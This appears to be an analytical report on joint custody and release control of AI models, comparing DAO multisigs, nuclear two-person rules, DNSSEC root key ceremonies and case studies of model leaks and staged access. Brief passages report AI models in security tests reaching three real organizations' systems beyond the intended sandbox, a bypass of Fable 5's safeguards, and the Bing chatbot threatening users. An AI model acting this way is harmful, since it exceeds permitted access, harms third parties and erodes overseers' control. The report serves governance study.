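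Halting the network has become a common response to theft. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* reports that validators of Berachain, another blockchain, stopped their network during a theft of more than $128 million from the exchange Balancer and related services, so that Berachain's developers could recover users' money. Such rescues work only if the stolen coins are still on a network controlled by people willing to cooperate. Neutron's attacker, for example, kept the money that had already reached Ethereum.

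### Whether emergency councils restore central control

Beanstalk gave up automatic execution after the theft. Its developers shut off the voting system and paused the project until August 2022. Holders now vote on a website, and the signers of a multisig wallet check that proposals do what they claim and carry out the holders' decisions. Beanstalk Farms (2022) said that the signers were "not intended to have decision making power."

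The signers still have the physical power to act without a vote or refuse to carry one out. Beanstalk first required signatures from five of seven signers. It planned to require five of nine before reopening, and its documentation confirms that it did. Blocking a decision now takes five signers instead of three, but a dishonest group can seek the five signatures it needs from nine signers rather than seven.

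Pahari and colleagues object that elected councils undermine the purpose of a DAO, because a few people end up making the decisions, as in a traditional organization. Two of the DAOs they studied, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, have councils of seven that serve for six months, and each member has one vote. Where three voters usually decide an open vote, an elected council may spread control more widely, even though it is more centralized on paper. It also makes it clear who is responsible for reading the proposals.

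Central control is a fault if the arrangement is meant to prevent a small group from taking over. A council that can move money or release a model by itself brings that danger back, and a government could pressure its members. The validators who took back the stolen coins could use the same power to seize a dissident's coins.

A council that can only delay or veto is much less dangerous, because a mistaken or bribed council can block something useful but cannot release anything. The holders can limit that harm, for instance by letting a large majority override a veto after a few weeks. For an AI model, this would keep the final decision with all the keyholders while letting a smaller group, with time to read each proposal, stop a release before it becomes irreversible.

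The members' identities also matter. Beanstalk Farms described its signers as an anonymous and diverse group of respected community members and core contributors. Anonymity may protect them from threats, but it also means outsiders cannot check whether they work together, or even whether the nine signers are nine different people. Members of a council for an AI model would probably be publicly known organizations, so outsiders could at least check who owns and funds them.

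## Older institutions that require several keyholders

Beanstalk's signers are anonymous, but the volunteers who have helped guard the internet's root key since 2010 are named on a public list. Armed forces have kept nuclear weapons under the control of more than one person for much longer. Both arrangements have lasted long enough for equipment to break and keyholders to retire, so they can show problems that a young cryptocurrency project may not have had yet.

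### Always and never

Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with something that one person could use to cause a catastrophe. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that armed forces routinely apply the rule when handling nuclear weapons, and that Russia's nuclear guard forces require three people. Anthropic's two-person access to model weights is based on the same idea.

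Coded locks guard against a different danger, that everyone near the weapon agrees to use it or that thieves have taken it. The weapon will not work without a code, which a higher authority can withhold from the crew until it authorizes use. The crew then cannot use the weapon unless a distant keyholder consents, even if they all make the same mistake.

These safeguards conflict with the need to keep nuclear weapons ready for use. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan explains that the American military had to keep its nuclear forces effective at all times, even after a catastrophic attack, while never allowing a serious accident or unauthorized use. A lock that prevents unauthorized use also prevents retaliation if an enemy kills everyone who knows the code.

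An arsenal can guard against both failed and unauthorized launches by having several two-person crews and requiring both members of a crew to act. Suppose each officer has a 2% chance of being unable to act and a 1% chance of being willing to launch without orders, all independently. A single crew would fail to carry out an order 4% of the time and launch without orders 0.01% of the time. With three such crews, any of which could act, all three would fail 0.006% of the time, while the risk of an unauthorized launch would rise to 0.03%. If the crews shared a base, however, one attack could destroy them all.

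Waiting a few weeks for a missing signature on a release will rarely be disastrous for an AI project, so the project can put more weight on "never." "Always" matters more for the power to stop a model.

### The submarine B-59

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped signaling depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was ready to fire it, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. Popular versions add that the launch needed three officers' consent, rather than the usual two, only because Arkhipov happened to be aboard. *Papers*, a Lawrence Journal-World news report from the 2002 conference that publicized the incident, quotes Thomas Blanton of the National Security Archive, a research group, as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov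 saved the world."

In his own account, given at a 1997 conference in Moscow, Arkhipov played down both his role and how close Savitsky came to firing, according to an article posted by the National Security Archive. He described American planes blinding the men on the bridge with searchlights. Savitsky might have ordered an emergency dive by reflex, he said, and once the submarine was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the planes had been firing at it or around it. The Archive reads the talk as implicitly confirming that the captain could have used the torpedo.

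It is therefore uncertain how close Savitsky came to firing, and whether he needed Arkhipov's consent or simply took his advice. He might also have held back without Arkhipov. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) counts three Soviet submarines that surfaced during the crisis, and none of them fired.

If Arkhipov's submarine had dived, all the officers would have had the same reason to think they were under attack, so requiring three of them to agree might have given little more protection than requiring one.

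### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, because extra guards might introduce a shared fault, rely on one another or encourage managers to take more risks.

Sagan's article illustrates common faults with jet engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. If *f* is the chance that an engine fails during a flight, and the plane can fly on one engine, the chance of losing all *n* engines is:

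P = 1 − (1 − 0.4f)^n + (0.6f)^n

If *f* is 1%, which is far higher than for a real engine, the risk is 1.0% with one engine, 0.8% with two, 1.2% with three and 1.6% with four. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

Guards can be dangerous in the same way, because each one is another insider. Two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her in 1984. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

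Whether a new AI keyholder adds this danger depends on what the keyholder can reach. A keyholder with a separate copy of the model adds it, just as an extra engine can start a fire that destroys the plane, but one who can only vote does not. If the project gives voters access to the systems that hold the weights so they can check the model, each new voter is also another person who could steal the weights.

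To show what shirking might do, Sagan imagined that a lone guard is effective 75% of the time and that each added guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn replied that the result depends heavily on that assumption. Each added guard might instead reduce everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, or by only 5%. The chance that at least one guard is effective would then be:

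| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of current level | Each loses 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers Sagan's version less plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces, but says there are no public data on how strong the effect is. Mock attacks at American nuclear sites could help measure it, although guards know when a test is under way and may shirk less than usual. AI projects could run a similar test by occasionally giving reviewers a flawed safety report and counting how many notice.

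More guards can also make a site safer in ways that Sagan's model leaves out. A small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. Bunn argues that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, while one among 20 guards probably would not be.

Sagan illustrates overconfidence with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, so that the second could hold if the first leaked. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, worried that cold weather would affect the first seal. The company's four senior managers initially supported a delay, but all changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and both failed.

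Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's argument on a computer. In the simulation, shared faults could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a shared fault, as happened with *Challenger*. The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, not how often real guards behave this way.

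Don Norman, who studies how people use technology, argued in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that the most dedicated workers will get around a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords. The Axie DAO similarly let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf because the network was busy.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They recommend removing the hazard where possible. For an AI model, filtering the training data would be one way to do this.

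### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses computers use. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let a computer check whether an address is genuine. Each signature depends on another higher up, and the chain ends at the root key. ICANN, the nonprofit organization that coordinates internet names, manages this key through its IANA staff.

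The key is stored in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, people meet at one of the sites for a ceremony to sign three months' worth of lower-level keys with it. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* explains that three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must take part, and that IANA tries to have at least four there in case one is unable to participate. An administrator runs the ceremony from a script, a witness records any departure from it, and an outside auditor attends. IANA streams the event and publishes the recording, script and software.

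Each volunteer keeps a key to a safe-deposit box at the site, not the root key itself. The box holds a card needed to activate the devices. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a presentation by the head of IANA (Davies, 2020), mentions that staff had drilled open the boxes of two volunteers who resigned, so the rule of three is not an absolute physical barrier against ICANN itself. Davies explains that the design mainly aims to prevent undetected access, because ICANN can replace the key if it discovers a break-in. A developer whose AI weights leak cannot fix the problem by replacing them.

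Even replacing the root key is slow, because computers around the world have to add the new one to the keys they trust. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* says the latest key was created in April 2024. It came into use on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, although some systems reportedly had problems.

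### What happened when holders could not meet

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, a safe failed to open. A locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill through the lock, and the organizers worried that the volunteers would have to fly home. The ceremony took place four days late, which did no harm because the signatures were for April to June.

The pandemic was a harder test. The next ceremony was due in Virginia on April 23. If it never took place, computers around the world would start failing to look up internet addresses in July, according to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020). Three of that site's seven volunteers lived in the United States, but only two of them could attend on the planned date.

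If each of the seven had a 20% chance of missing the ceremony, independently of the others, fewer than three would have been available only about 0.5% of the time. But travel restrictions affected nearly all of them at once. ICANN had chosen volunteers from around the world to make collusion harder, though Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency.

ICANN considered using the volunteers' credentials without the volunteers in the room. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the system. ICANN went ahead after consulting the volunteers. Four of them sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in Los Angeles, and the ceremony moved to California. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that only seven people were on site, all of them staff. The volunteers watched by video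 and could interrupt.

The ceremony succeeded, but for a short time one organization physically had everything it needed to use the key. The volunteers could still raise the alarm, but they could no longer prevent the key's use by staying away. ICANN had designed its sites to allow a staff-only ceremony, but Davies admits that it had not clearly defined when to hold one. An AI project that wants its threshold to survive an emergency should decide in advance who may relax it and under what conditions.

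Staff also signed nine months of keys instead of three, so nobody would have to meet again that year. Signing in advance makes delay less dangerous, but AI keyholders who did the same would need a separate, faster way to halt the model. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, even an emergency ceremony is expected to take 48 to 72 hours to convene.

### What newer arrangements lack

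The root key's volunteers undergo background checks every five years, and nobody directly affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root of the domain name system, can serve, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*. The 14 volunteers who attend ceremonies are listed under 13 countries. Another seven hold cards for restoring the key after a disaster, and 12 people are ready to replace anyone who leaves. Chainflip, by contrast, accepted connections from a validator that had registered the day before. But vetting has limits. Sagan points out in CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security* that insiders took part or helped in every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

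ICANN had two sites, so it could have moved the February ceremony to Virginia if the safe had stayed shut. Multichain also had several computers, but they all ran under one person's cloud account.

Cryptocurrency has public records at least as complete as IANA's, yet nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days. At IANA's root key ceremonies, by contrast, people have a duty to watch while the key is in use. The administrator is clearly in charge but can't use the key alone, so the project has a responsible leader and still requires several keyholders to act together.

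Regular ceremonies give everyone practice mostly at the routine procedure. Until 2020, IANA had solved every problem on the day it arose and had never had to turn to its worst-case plans.

There is no public record of anyone stealing or misusing the root key since 2010. That is encouraging, but 16 years is a short time to observe a rare event. Even if the risk were 17% a year, about one such system in 20 would go 16 years without a theft. It is also unclear how many people have seriously tried, since a stolen root key would be harder to turn into money than a stolen cryptocurrency key.

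The keyholders in these institutions don't have to judge whether to act, either. The internet needs new signatures every quarter, so the volunteers at the ceremonies only check that the staff follow the procedure. Officers who receive a launch order have to establish that it is genuine, but not decide whether the war is wise. Keyholders deciding whether to release an AI model would have to judge the release itself, and they could make the wrong decision even if they followed every step correctly.

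Nuclear weapons have a longer record, but much of it is secret, and the story of B-59 took 40 years to become widely known. In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan concluded that the American military controlled its nuclear weapons less well during the Cold War than people thought at the time, but better than they should have expected.

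## What has happened when several parties held an AI model

There is no public record of a frontier model under joint custody, so the closest evidence comes from looser arrangements. In some cases, several developers could each build a similar model. In others, a company shared its model with chosen outsiders, or two bodies were supposed to approve the model's use.

| Case | Who had control or access | What happened |
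|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Several developers able to build it | Two researchers published a replica 75 days before OpenAI released the original |
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft tested an early version without the joint safety board's approval |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta and approved researchers | The weights appeared online about a week after the announcement |
| Mistral's model, 2024 | Mistral and early customers | A customer's employee posted the weights |
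| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic and more than 40 organizations | Outsiders reportedly used it from the day of its announcement |

None of these cases is publicly known to have led to serious harm, so they are better evidence of how control fails than of how much damage a failure can do.

### Several developers able to build the same model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company withheld the largest version because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, and it published smaller versions over the following months.

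Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI employees and others, he decided not to. He worried that ignoring OpenAI's caution would make it harder for developers to hold back a truly dangerous model later, though he did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous. His version also performed worse than the original.

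On August 22, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied at Brown University, published their own replica. It had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days between the announcement and OpenAI's release of its full model in November. Anyone could download the replica for the last 75 of those days, so OpenAI's decision kept a model of this size from the public for 189 days. Leahy had planned to publish on July 1, so his decision not to accounted for at most about seven weeks of those 189 days.

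Having more capable developers made publication more likely, since only one pair had to be willing. The unilateralist's curse works the same way, but it concerns harmful actions, and OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. With hindsight, withholding GPT-2 may have been a mistake that Gokaslan and Cohen ended early. They could not have been sure of that in August, though OpenAI had by then published a version half the size of the largest.

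Leahy's restraint did not last either. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which later published its own large language models.

### Weights shared with chosen outsiders

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. The license prohibited commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on an online forum, and anyone could download them.

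Meta had given each approved researcher a separate copy, so any of them could leak the model. The number of holders was a direct cause of the leak, although a single Meta employee could also have leaked the model. By July Meta had received more than 100,000 requests for access, which would have been hard to vet carefully.

Two US senators criticized Meta in June for releasing the model with too few safeguards, and warned of fraud and harassment. But no major incident has been publicly traced to the leak. Programmers soon got the smaller versions running on laptops, and in July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, that most businesses could use freely. The leak therefore gave the public this kind of model a few months before Meta released one itself.

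Mistral, a French AI company, lost control of a model in a similar way. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted the weights of a capable model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had trained that model from Llama 2, which it could do because Meta had published Llama 2.

Mensch did not demand that the user take the files down, and jokingly suggested crediting Mistral. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but not undo it. The leak happened because Mistral had shared the model with customers, but the company's relaxed response suggests that little was at stake.

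### Access without the weights

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview much more dangerous because it was unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software. On April 7, 2026, the company announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model so that they could repair their systems first. They did not receive its weights.

A few people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, but not for cybersecurity, and supported this with screenshots and a live demonstration.

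Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had so far found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought such a failure was almost inevitable. Interviewed for *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he pointed out that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 4% with 40 people and 95% with 3,000. A list of 40 organizations can therefore make the group with access look smaller than it is.

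Lindner's argument fits this case only partly. According to public accounts, the access came through a vendor that worked for Anthropic, not through one of the organizations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic might have had the same problem if it had used that vendor but shared the model with no one else. Before the announcement, Anthropic had also exposed information about Mythos by leaving it in a publicly accessible database, a mistake that didn't depend on other parties holding the model.

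The later evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of the misuse cases involved a Mythos-class model or a related Fable model, and that was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on that model's outputs. However, Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found and could not include misuse it had missed.

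Because the outsiders apparently had access to the model rather than a copy of its weights, Anthropic could still shut them out, which Meta and Mistral could not do. For the most capable of these models, keeping the weights in one place probably limited the harm more than choosing the recipients carefully did.

Limiting access to approved organizations also kept out people who might have used the model well. According to a Tech Brew (2026) headline, the unapproved forum group had Mythos before the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for defending civilian networks.

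### A joint safety board without a lock

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and had access to its models before the public did. Their joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without first getting the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024, about a year and a half after it took place. Microsoft at first denied having used any OpenAI model in India. Later that month it confirmed that Bing had shown some users results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

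Some of OpenAI's own directors hadn't known about the test either. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Keach Hagey writes that one director learned of it from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it. Around the same time, Altman said that the joint safety board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Another director, Helen Toner, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

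Giving Microsoft the model made the unapproved test possible. The agreement required both companies' consent, but Microsoft could physically run the test by itself. A technical lock would have prevented the test, but a stricter voting rule on the same board would not have.

The immediate harm seems to have been small. Some people who tried the chatbot complained that it was rude or behaved strangely. Their complaints were useful evidence of these problems, but Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023, and the chatbot insulted and threatened some users. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had warned Microsoft against moving too quickly. If so, the less cautious of the two holders decided when the public could use the model.

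The board is not publicly known to have blocked a release. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. This is one former employee's impression, and companies do not usually announce that a review has delayed a release. Even a board that never blocks a release could prompt engineers to fix problems before they submit a model.

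### When a government said no

The clearest public example of a second party stopping a model came in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) describes it as a version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for cybersecurity. Days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to limit Fable 5 and Mythos to US citizens, which would have excluded some Anthropic employees. Anthropic then withdrew both models for everyone.

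The parties disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. One unnamed source told Albergotti that the White House also suspected a China-linked group, which the source did not identify, of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their discussions.

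A person close to the White House said the warning about the problem with the safeguards came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models. If so, wider access gave a second company the chance to find a weakness that it could not fix itself, and to alert someone with the power to act.

Fortune (2026) reports that two weeks after the order, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, for a small group of defenders. It did not change the limits on Fable 5. Meanwhile, some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, had kept their access to the older Mythos Preview, according to Outlook Business. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received an invitation but could not get access.

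The two-week interruption blocked some useful work. Whether the block was a mistake overall depends on how serious the weakness was, which Sacks and Anthropic disagreed about. The more cautious party prevailed, as it would under a unanimity rule, but only after the release. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the order would have come too late to restrict them.

The same summer, the government also delayed a broad release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as described earlier. These cases are better evidence than the Deployment Safety Board that a second party can stop a company, because the government could enforce its decisions. They are weaker evidence about joint custody, because the government did not need to hold a key and could have acted no matter how many owners the model had.

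### A safety test between two companies

Working with a partner can also create confusion about who is responsible for a precaution. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed or interacted with the systems of three real organizations during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

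Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test records. Two of the organizations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen information. It took full responsibility and suspended tests that could reach the public internet.

The division of work contributed to the mistake, but a single company can make a similar one. As Commey recounts, OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion at Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. Having several developers helped in one respect, because OpenAI's disclosure of that incident prompted Anthropic to begin a review to look for failures of its own.

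### What early access achieved

The benefits of sharing Mythos Preview are easier to document than the harm. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026, *The Oracle's Gambit*). Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A US official also said that a Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified government systems during an authorized test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

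These successes do not show how many attacks the repairs prevented. Attackers might never have exploited some of the flaws, and Anthropic could have found some of them without sharing the model. But outside organizations know their own software, and only they can install the repairs on their systems. A company that kept such a model entirely to itself would give up much of this protection.

### Two models of when to release

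Two mathematical models from 2026 address how long such a head start should last. Landolt and colleagues start from the fact that defenders have more to do than attackers. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and distribute a repair, and then wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw, or study a repair after it appears, and then build a working attack.

In their model, each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. If the chance of success is 25%, the step takes four weeks on average. A panel of simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the chances from test results for several AI models. Adding up the average times for a single flaw gives the following comparison, in which anyone without Mythos Preview uses the older Claude Opus 4.6:

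| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have a working attack | Defenders distribute a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | After 11.7 weeks | After 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | After 7.1 weeks | After 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | After 11.7 weeks | After 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to both sides speeds up defenders by three weeks and attackers by more than four. Giving it to defenders first lets them, on average, distribute a repair before attackers are ready, but the repair still takes about nine more weeks to reach every user.

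In the full calculation, moving both sides from the older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview made attacks about 26% more frequent and hardly changed the defenders' losses. Giving defenders Mythos Preview while attackers stayed with Opus 4.6 cut the defenders' losses by about 28%. To test how much this depended on the panel's estimates, Landolt and colleagues varied them at random. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on which two AI models they compared.

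For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 12 weeks with one flaw to repair and 24 weeks with two. These figures are rough because they depend on an assumed cost of delay and on repair times averaged across the software industry. In the model used to calculate them, defenders can also see exactly how far the attackers have got, which makes them stronger than they are in reality.

More importantly, attackers in this model get nothing until the head start ends. The forum group's access on the first day contradicts that assumption, even if the group did no harm. The model also leaves out competition between developers, so no rival can publish an equivalent before the 24 weeks end.

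### When rivals will soon catch up

Commey models this second problem by examining whom a restriction delays. A government's hackers may be able to steal a model, train their own or use a foreign one, while a small hospital may have to wait for a public release. If the hackers find a substitute sooner than the hospital does, withholding the model can leave the hospital further behind them.

Let λ be the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that the group still has none after *t* years is:

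e^(−λt)

A public release adds the same amount to the group's expected access at that time. In Commey's illustrative figures, the average wait for a substitute is 1.05 years for skilled attackers and 1.43 years for ordinary defenders. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack one. A release at that point would help the defenders more if the model were equally useful to both groups.

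That does not make release the better choice. Unskilled attackers may have no other way to get a comparable model, so a release gives them nearly the full benefit of the model. Commey also counts the extra harm from released weights, which nobody can take back. When attackers already have an equivalent model, withholding is worthwhile only if the misuse and lasting harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

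Commey compared four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by publication, publishing weights with safeguards, and publishing weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, early access in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and publishing with few restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations when Commey widened the range of assumptions and in 8% when he narrowed it.

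Controlled access was best in 25% of combinations when skilled attackers were assumed to be slowest to find substitutes, and in 13% when they were fastest. The share of combinations in which it was best rose from 3% to 38% when misuse by unskilled attackers was assumed to be severe.

Commey also gives a formula for whether a head start works. Suppose defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the model becomes public after τ years. The chance that a defender is ready before either event is:

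P = μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative rate for defenders, protection takes an average of about five months. Combining that with the 24-week head start from the other model gives:

| Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Chance that a 24-week head start works | Chance if the head start had no end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 years | 58% | 72% |
| 5.5 months | 47% | 53% |
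| 1 month | 17% | 17% |

The middle row may be closest to current conditions. According to figures from the UK's AI Security Institute that Commey cites, the best open-weight models in July 2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months in 2025. But the gap between release dates is only a rough guide to when attackers can use a substitute. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommended using at least 64 specialized chips to run it.

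Extending the head start hardly helps if rivals will catch up in a month, but faster repairs help much more. With attackers 5.5 months behind, cutting the defenders' average repair time from five months to one would raise their chance of success from 47% to 84%. A developer that expects competition should therefore help recipients install repairs quickly rather than simply withhold the model for longer.

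Neither model includes leaks from the chosen recipients, but Commey's formula can easily be extended to include them. Suppose each recipient has a leak rate of 1% a year, and any leak gives attackers the full capability. With attackers otherwise 5.5 months behind, sharing with 40 recipients would lower each defender's chance of being ready in time from 47% to 44%, and sharing with 400 would lower it to 28%. The larger group would be worthwhile only if the additional 360 recipients made up for this by protecting software that the first 40 could not.
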